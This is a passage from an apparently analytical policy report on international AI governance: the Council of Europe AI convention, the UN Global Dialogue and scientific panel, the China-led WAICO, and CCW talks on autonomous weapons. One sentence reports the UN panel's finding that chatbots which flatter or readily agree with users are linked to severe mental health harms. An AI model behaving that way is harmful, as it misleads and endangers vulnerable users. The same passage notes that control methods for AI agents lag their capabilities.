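"Adopt or maintain" is the most important phrase because it appears in so many articles. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that a state may comply by passing new measures or applying existing ones, and that these can include guidance with no legal force. The report adds that no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. This helps explain why governments could agree on so many topics at once. They were promising to apply existing duties to a new technology,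 and had little need to trade a loss on one topic for a gain on another.

The chapter on remedies is more specific. Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, and the agency turns down an applicant. The state must have measures to ensure that the agency documents the system and that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision. The applicant must also have an effective way to complain to an authority. These duties apply only if the system could "significantly affect" human rights, and the duty to provide information for contesting a decision applies only if AI made or "substantially informed" that decision. Each state defines these thresholds, consistently with its human rights obligations.

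The treaty requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. To help, the Council of Europe has developed a voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA, which states that have not signed the treaty can also use. About 30 countries took part in a training session on it in June 2025.

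The firmest duties are procedural. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report on its implementation within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, help to settle disputes and consider amendments, but it cannot fine a state or order it to change its law.

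In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention would create legal obligations with low precision and very little delegation. It might still gain some force indirectly through the European Court of Human Rights. Stoyanova points out that the court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. General principles on AI could therefore influence its judgments against member states. That would not affect the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

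### How Article 3 limits the treaty

Under Article 3, the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

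Negotiators allowed this choice to secure American participation. US negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for the public use of AI, partly because the Biden administration had limited legal authority over private companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, but the United States might have withdrawn from the talks, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*. The European Commission did secure the requirement that each state declare its choice.

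Three signatories had filed declarations on companies by October 2026:

- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors.
- The EU will also apply them to private actors, by means of its AI Act. Its declaration adds that other EU laws may contribute.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Its declaration does not name any.

Once the treaty is in force for Norway and the EU, they would have to apply its principles and its rules on remedies to a private bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Ukraine would still have to address the risks, but it could rely on an industry code, because the explanatory report allows voluntary measures. If a government agency used the same software, the treaty would apply in full in all three places.

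National security is also exempt, although here the EU and the United States had the opposite priorities. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. American officials wanted it covered so that, according to Hoxtell, governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The United States eventually gave way. The final text does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law. The treaty still covers ordinary police work.

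The exemption for national defence is broader. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The Council was therefore a poor venue for rules on military AI, which was a drawback of using an established treaty-making body.

Finally, the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Together with the choice on private actors, this leaves a large gap for advanced AI. A company that trains and tests a new model before release is a private actor working on an unreleased system, so the treaty may require very little of its government. The risks at this stage were among the main concerns at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, whose texts covered fewer topics than the treaty but dealt more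 directly with these risks.

Similarly, the preamble encourages states to consider AI's effects on jobs, but no article creates a specific duty to workers. Article 18 requires states to take "due account" of children's needs and leaves more detailed rules to other instruments, such as the Council of Europe's treaty on child sexual abuse.

### Signatures and ratifications

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the twenty-first signatory a month later. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council of Europe's overview also lists the EU as the only party.

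The treaty needs ratifications from five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more, at least three of them from member states. Three months after the last required ratification, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the next month. If that ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

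Some websites have wrongly reported that this has already happened. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) reported in an August 2025 update that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force that November. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but no signatory had done so. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France does not appear in the Dutch table because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members.

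Of the 20 states that have signed in their own name, 15 are Council of Europe members. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, so six of the eleven non-member states that helped to negotiate the text have not signed it. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration. China has not signed and took no part in the negotiations, so once the treaty is in force it could join only by invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party.

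### The dispute over depth

Critics argue that the convention is binding but shallow. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called its principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" in comments published by SecurityWeek, and doubted that they could be enforced effectively. Stoyanova finds that the treaty fails to spell out what existing human rights require when a government uses AI, which was one of its original purposes. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly also found the text general and abstract, and urged member states to apply it fully to private actors.

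The EU's ratification, which was the first, supports this criticism. According to the legal text on EU Monitor, the EU plans to implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Ratification has therefore changed little, though it could make it harder for the EU to abandon the protections in those laws later. The treaty would require bigger changes in countries that have no independent oversight of AI and no way for people to complain about AI systems, but these countries may also lack the money and expertise to build effective oversight bodies.

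Stoyanova nevertheless disputes that abstract duties must be weaker than detailed ones. The EU's AI Act has a category of high-risk systems, but a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum can fall outside it if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no such category, so its general obligations apply to every AI system within its scope. This argument is fair for Article 4 and the principles, but less persuasive for the remedies, where states decide for themselves which effects on human rights are significant.

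The other main defence is that a framework convention is only a first step. The AI convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and governments have deepened other framework treaties through protocols, most successfully on ozone. A state that had chosen "other appropriate measures" could change its declaration and apply the treaty's obligations to companies without anyone else's agreement. A group of states could also negotiate a protocol that bound only those that ratified it. Amending the convention itself would be hardest, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and each country that joins is another that can block it.

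The convention does not require any of these steps or set a timetable for them. The Conference of the Parties, which would consider proposals for new instruments, cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

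## The UN Global Dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization: wide agendas with different legal forms

Two more forums with very wide agendas began in July 2026. The UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Both forums deal with safety, economic development and access to AI for poorer countries.

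The Dialogue creates no legal obligations. The WAICO agreement is a treaty, but it commits its members to running and paying for an organisation and does not set rules for AI systems, so the two differ less in practice than in legal form.

| | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | Opportunities, the AI divide, safety, human rights and oversight | Access to AI, cooperation, standards, risks |
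| Exempt | Military AI | Military AI |
| Decision rule | None for the outcome, because the co-chairs write a summary | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails |
| Leading powers | Open to all UN members; the US took part at working level | China founded and hosts it; the US has not joined |
| Legal force and depth | Non-binding, with no new duties | A treaty, with duties mainly towards the organisation |

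### What resolution 79/325 allows

The Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Compact is an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, and neither is a treaty. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a global dialogue on AI and a scientific panel to inform it.

The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to the Chinese-language news report *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Establishing New Global AI Governance Mechanisms* (Pan, 2025), the resolution set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. It tasked the Dialogue with discussing policy and building consensus to support the UN's development goals and help close the digital divide.

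This mandate allows governments to exchange views and find common ground, but it does not start treaty negotiations. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations to states. The Assembly could convene a treaty conference on AI, as it has on other subjects, but that would require a separate decision. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) concludes that the UN's current initiatives on civilian AI cannot lead to binding law, and finds no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate civilian AI.

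When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for a coalition of developing countries and China, asked for fair access to AI and respect for sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the EU, expected the new bodies to help countries share knowledge and build capacity. Neither of these large blocs presented the resolution as a step towards regulation. The Assembly therefore chose a wide agenda and a non-binding form in the same process, so the Dialogue is not an example of a planned treaty that failed because it covered too many topics.

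### The first session in Geneva

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the session, which had four clusters of topics:

- AI's opportunities and implications;
- the AI divide between countries;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different national rules can work together;
- human rights and human oversight of AI systems.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. In the same speech, he called for a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a pledge on child safety, but the Dialogue had no power to adopt either.

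Guterres also said 193 nations were taking part. All 193 UN members could attend, but the co-chairs counted delegations from 163, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came, along with over 1,000 companies, campaign groups, universities and other organisations. The number of delegations was nearly twice the number of endorsements the New Delhi Declaration had received in February, but sending a delegation to a discussion commits a government to even less than endorsing a declaration.

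The session ended without a negotiated text. The co-chairs later published their own summary of the discussions and of "emerging areas of convergence". Governments did not have to sign the summary and could not block it. Tammsaar had told delegates that the objective was to understand their differences better, not to eliminate them.

This format made it easy for governments with opposing views to attend. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific baseline. To agree on a joint text, they would have had to reconcile these positions or leave them out.

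The session on safety came closest to practical proposals. Its Costa Rican co-chair said that "the world does not need more AI principles" and proposed what she called minimal viable interoperability, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another automatic transcript. Under her proposal, countries would work on shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and methods for testing AI in many languages before the 2027 session. They could later recognise each other's tests and audits.

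Even this modest plan would be hard to carry out. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys described its attempt to build an AI model that would match the requirements of different rulebooks. A standard from ISO, the international standards body, used "transparency" to mean that a model's outputs should be explainable, while the EU's AI Act used it to mean supplying evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

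Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, avoided presenting the Dialogue as a regulator, calling it "not a top-down platform" and offering "pathways" for cooperation that were deliberately not prescriptive. One pathway would connect regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI applications under official supervision, so that several countries could run a test together and share the evidence.

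### Capacity-building, safety and a possible trade

The organisers consulted governments and other groups for six months before the session and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that only governments ranked capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

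Issue linkage, in which richer countries pay for capacity-building and poorer ones accept safety rules, would require some governments to want safety rules enough to pay for them. The consultation does not show how many such governments exist, because it gives one ranking for governments as a whole. The split it found was between governments and everyone else, and only governments can make treaties. A campaign group that cares most about safety has no vote and no computing power to offer.

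The two sides would also need something to exchange. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China another 15%. They could supply the most capacity, but most developers of advanced AI are also based there, so in a simple trade the two countries would both pay for the capacity and accept most of the safety restrictions.

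Poorer countries have less to offer in return. They could adopt common testing standards, share incident reports, or open their markets to systems that pass agreed tests. These offers might appeal to a government that wants its own standards to spread, but they are unlikely to be enough for the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI altogether. The EU has shown more interest in common safety rules, but all countries outside the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the panel's figures.

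Guterres proposed both halves of such a bargain in Geneva, but he listed safety and capacity as separate priorities and did not make either conditional on the other. He asked for common safety baselines for advanced AI and common methods to verify risks. He also said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a related capacity-building network.

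A linked proposal could, for example, let the fund pay for computing power only in countries that had adopted the common tests. It would also need commitments from the countries that host the leading developers, which could otherwise finance the fund while leaving their own companies unregulated. No such exchange appears among the main themes CADE reports from the co-chairs' summary, although the summary includes calls for more investment in computing power and skills.

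### A scientific panel that makes no recommendations

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report in Geneva. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The report covers seven domains:

1. AI science and where it is heading
2. Applications in society
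3. Economic implications
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Cultural and individual flourishing, and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

This is at least as wide as the Dialogue's own agenda, but some of the findings are specific. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lag behind. It documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily. It also argued that the AI divide concerns who can influence AI's development as well as who can use it.

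The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. This is a reasonable concern for a body that serves both Washington and Beijing. A government that disliked a recommendation would have a reason to attack the findings behind it. If the panel had called for binding limits on advanced AI, the dispute over those limits could have spread to its estimates of how fast AI agents are improving.

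But the panel also warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Someone therefore has to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete, and neither UN body has that job. The panel supplies evidence and leaves policy to governments, and the Dialogue where governments meet takes no decisions. The panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue's 2027 session. In the meantime, the panel plans shorter briefs, including one on how well different governance instruments work.

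### What the WAICO agreement obliges members to do

WAICO's purposes are about as broad as the Dialogue's. According to Magliveras's article-by-article account, it aims to make AI available to all, expand international cooperation, narrow the AI divide, and address AI's risks. It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development, and try to align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Article 3 limits all this work to civilian AI.

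Members' clearest obligation is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, will set the amounts and may take members' level of development into account. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes. WAICO may accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work.

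The agreement is binding but shallow, in the sense used for the other forums. None of the functions Magliveras lists would require a member to test an AI model, ban a use of AI or regulate a company. Members will discuss governance rules and try to bring them closer together, but a country could pay its dues, attend every meeting and leave its AI policy unchanged.

This is common in treaties that found organisations, as opposed to treaties that set rules. The World Health Organization's constitution, which governments signed in 1946, created a body to work on almost any health problem. The organisation's members did not adopt their treaty on tobacco until 2003. It covers only that subject and requires its parties to act on matters such as advertising and health warnings. A count of binding agreements would include both treaties, although the obligations they place on governments are very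 different.

WAICO could develop in a similar way. Magliveras suggests that it might eventually issue legally binding principles and guidelines on AI without another treaty, but does not identify an article that gives the Council this power over members' policies. An earlier proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, would have given WAICO authority to harmonise safety standards and carry out monitoring. The organisation that governments founded in Shanghai has a much weaker mandate for aligning standards.

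WAICO's limited mandate is a greater obstacle to stronger action than its decision rule. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could be enough in an organisation of 29, and a single vote in an organisation of three, but the correct minimums for a full vote at quorum are 14 and two. No country, including China, has a permanent veto. WAICO can therefore overrule objections within its mandate, but the founding treaty gives it little to decide about how members regulate AI.

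### Who joined WAICO and who stayed out

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). At that point the treaty still needed two more ratifications.

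A low ratification threshold makes an early start likely but does not guarantee a large organisation. Magliveras points out that WAICO could begin with three members while the other signatories take years to ratify, or never do. Governments signed the WAICO agreement almost two years after the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the WAICO agreement may well enter into force first.

The first 29 signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these 37 as 16 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America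 and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and all EU member states are absent.

Any state can join if the Council approves its application, so these countries have not been excluded. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it already has its own binding rules. The United States would have to join an organisation that its main rival designed and hosts. The absence of the United States matters more than the number of members, because even an ambitious WAICO rule would not apply to the country with three quarters of the computing power in the panel's figures.

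A country can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Both could bring it technology and investment, and neither has so far required it to give up the other.

China has offered prospective members practical help. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that the Shanghai conference announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. President Xi Jinping also promised regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. This is a kind of trade in which members get access to technology and China gains partners and influence. It differs from the exchange of capacity for safety that the UN consultation might suggest.

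Two contributors to CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), disagree about how that influence will work. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO could normalise China's approach to AI governance, including its deference to state control of information. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organisation mostly gathers existing bilateral projects under one name. She expects standards to spread through Chinese models and infrastructure more than through documents. WAICO's record is too short to settle this, but if Blablová is right, a country could end up following Chinese standards without any treaty obligation.

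### What a universal forum can and cannot do

The strongest reason for a forum like the Dialogue is that most countries have had no say elsewhere. The scientific panel found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the major international discussions of AI governance. Some of these countries will still use AI systems that perform less safely in their languages, or depend on foreign companies for computing power.

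A universal forum can also give governments a common set of facts. Before the panel existed, a small country without AI researchers had to rely on companies or foreign governments to assess the risks. Participants in a July Brookings discussion said the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Several saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape global AI governance.

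Supporters can point to progress in building institutions, since non-binding texts led to working bodies within about three years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit a UN advisory body with moving the debate from principles to institutional design, and that body's report helped bring about both the Dialogue and the panel. They write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had itself proposed an international panel, so they have some stake in the panel's success. The non-binding texts have not yet led to any rule that a government or company must follow.

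Critics doubt that more discussion will change this. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the Geneva session abstract and saw no clear path forward. Magliveras is harsher and describes the UN as lost in "meaningless (but highly paid) discussions", which leaves room for newcomers such as China to take over its role. *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School that draws on 714 policy documents, recommends cooperation in specific domains over comprehensive agreement on broad principles, so that practical achievements in one domain would make further progress possible.

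The Dialogue could accommodate some of this. Costa Rica's list of common terms, documentation and incident reports is narrow enough for technical experts to work on, and a universal forum could help make the results acceptable to countries that did not write them. But the results would be voluntary, because narrowing the Dialogue's agenda would not give it the power to make rules.

The Dialogue's supporters also have little time. Its second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, and Guterres will have left office by then. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after New York unless the General Assembly gives it one.

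## Autonomous weapons: a single topic and no binding rules

The UN Global Dialogue covers only civilian AI, and the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national defence. Governments use a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They have worked on this one topic since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rules. In November 2026 they decided to keep drafting until 2028 and left open whether the result should be a treaty.

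Among AI forums, the CCW provides the strongest evidence against the idea that a narrow agenda leads to law. Unlike the AI summits, it has a procedure for making treaties and has used it to make binding rules on single types of weapon, but it has made none on autonomous weapons.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a 1980 framework convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The convention has 128 parties.

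A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would fit this structure. Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and eleven other states submitted a draft in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The parties decide by consensus, even on whether to start negotiating a protocol. A state that disliked a protocol could decline to ratify it, but the consensus rule also lets it stop other states from using the convention to bind themselves.

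Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). By the end of 2021 the group could not agree on any recommendations. In *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction* (2021), Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom blamed this on "the tyranny of consensus".

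The group's later instructions moved closer to a treaty text without calling for a treaty. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025).

### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Many governments favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role in the laws of war, wants to ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a navy could keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles, within limits, but could not release drones to find and kill people who match a profile.

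The expert group has agreed on much of the regulatory part. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Like the group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The report excludes a weapon if the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

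The fullest account of the report comes from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). States should:

- operate these weapons under responsible human command and control;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon;
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

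The report adds that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine, but it contains no agreed bans. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law and left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, even though many states supported it.

The United States argues for a non-binding text. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of a US working paper from early November 2026, the United States said that governments could revise such a text more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. This position predates the Trump administration. In 2022 the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and South Korea proposed "Principles and Good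 Practices", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

Russia says existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). At an earlier session, Russia and the United States objected to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion (Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*).

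The American point about speed is reasonable, but a voluntary text does little to reassure a government that fears its rivals will ignore it. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a meeting in New York that rules must assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests" (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A treaty would not automatically provide that assurance either, because a software update could allow a drone that once needed an operator's approval to attack without it, and an inspector who examined the hardware could not tell the difference.

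### The November 2026 review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last realistic chance to start negotiations before that deadline.

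Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for exactly that. The table uses details from Nihon Jiji Shimbun to compare their proposal with others and with the decision the conference adopted.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
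| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working.

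*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting, which Magnus Løvold followed for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed the proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they tried the term "framework protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

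Løvold attributes these last cuts to Russia, whose delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The meeting was closed, so this account relies on what people said in the corridors. The final document does not name the states that objected.

Under the adopted decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The group will examine how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what would help states follow that law, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must also adopt that report by consensus, so any state can block a recommendation for a treaty.

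Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss presidency called it a significant step forward and said that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

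The officials have a point, because drafting an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But the 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", and the two states that most opposed a treaty kept their veto over the instrument's legal status.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have negotiated on other single weapons, with very different results.

| Topic | Forum and decision rule | Result | US, Russia and China |
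|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW, consensus | Binding ban | All three joined |
| Landmines, 1996 | CCW, consensus | Binding restrictions but no general ban | All three joined |
| Landmines, 1997 | Separate conference, two-thirds vote possible | Binding ban | None joined |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate conference, two-thirds vote possible | Binding ban | None joined |
| Cluster munitions, 2011 | CCW, consensus | No agreement | No text to join |
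| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | CCW, consensus | Two more years of drafting | No text to join |

Every row concerns one type of weapon, so the number of topics cannot explain why some talks produced a ban and others produced nothing.

The first two rows are the best test of whether military value affects outcomes, because the same states considered both weapons under the same consensus rule at the CCW review conference in Vienna in 1995. They adopted the protocol on blinding lasers that October but could not agree on landmines until May 1996. Armies had laid landmines all over the world and still relied on them, while no army depended on blinding lasers. The laser ban also left out the lasers that armies did value. It covers only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so range-finders and target markers remain legal even if they blind someone by accident. By May 2026 the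 protocol had 111 parties.

Consensus can therefore produce binding law on a weapon that the leading powers can do without. When those powers wanted to keep landmines, the consensus rule produced a weaker treaty that limited how armies could use mines and required some mines to deactivate themselves.

Canada and other governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines then negotiated outside the CCW, among states that already accepted the aim, and adopted a treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The United States attended and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula. The others refused, and it did not sign. In the CCW, it could have blocked the text until it got the exception.

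Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006. The process produced a ban in 2008. In 2011 the United States and other military powers supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited only munitions made before 1980. This time supporters of strict rules used the veto. About fifty governments, many of them parties to the ban, opposed the protocol because they thought it would legitimise newer munitions.

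Leaving the CCW changed both the decision rule and the membership, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Both conferences could have adopted a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but neither needed a vote. The possibility of one probably discouraged obstruction. Still, the organisers had gathered states that wanted a ban, and they might have reached consensus without that possibility.

These treaties required substantial changes from some of their members. The landmine ban has about 160 parties, which have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the states with the largest remaining stockpiles stayed out, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because of the growing threat from Russia, which had never joined.

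Autonomous weapons resemble landmines in 1996 more than blinding lasers in 1995. The leading military powers are investing in them, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armed forces are already deploying them in Ukraine. They are also less clearly defined than landmines, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to missiles, drones, ships and air defences. A treaty on this single topic could therefore affect much of a modern arsenal.

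### Support for a treaty and ways round the veto

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things:

- Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some time supported a legally binding instrument.
- At the mid-point of the review conference, it counted 98 states in favour of one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these as supporting or open to negotiating one.
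- More than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.
- In October, 163 states voted for a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China was among the nine that abstained.

The consensus rule largely explains why there are no treaty negotiations, but removing it would not make the objecting states join a treaty. If the CCW had decided by a two-thirds vote of all its parties, a mandate to negotiate would have needed 86 votes. The 98 states would have been enough if at least 86 of them were parties and voted in favor, and negotiations would probably have begun. The United States and Russia could still have refused to ratify the result.

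Supporters may be able to get around the consensus rule within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate would just exceed it, but some that would negotiate with Russia and the United States may not want to do so over their objections. One state might also still be able to block the final protocol, because Article 8 says the conference must adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus.

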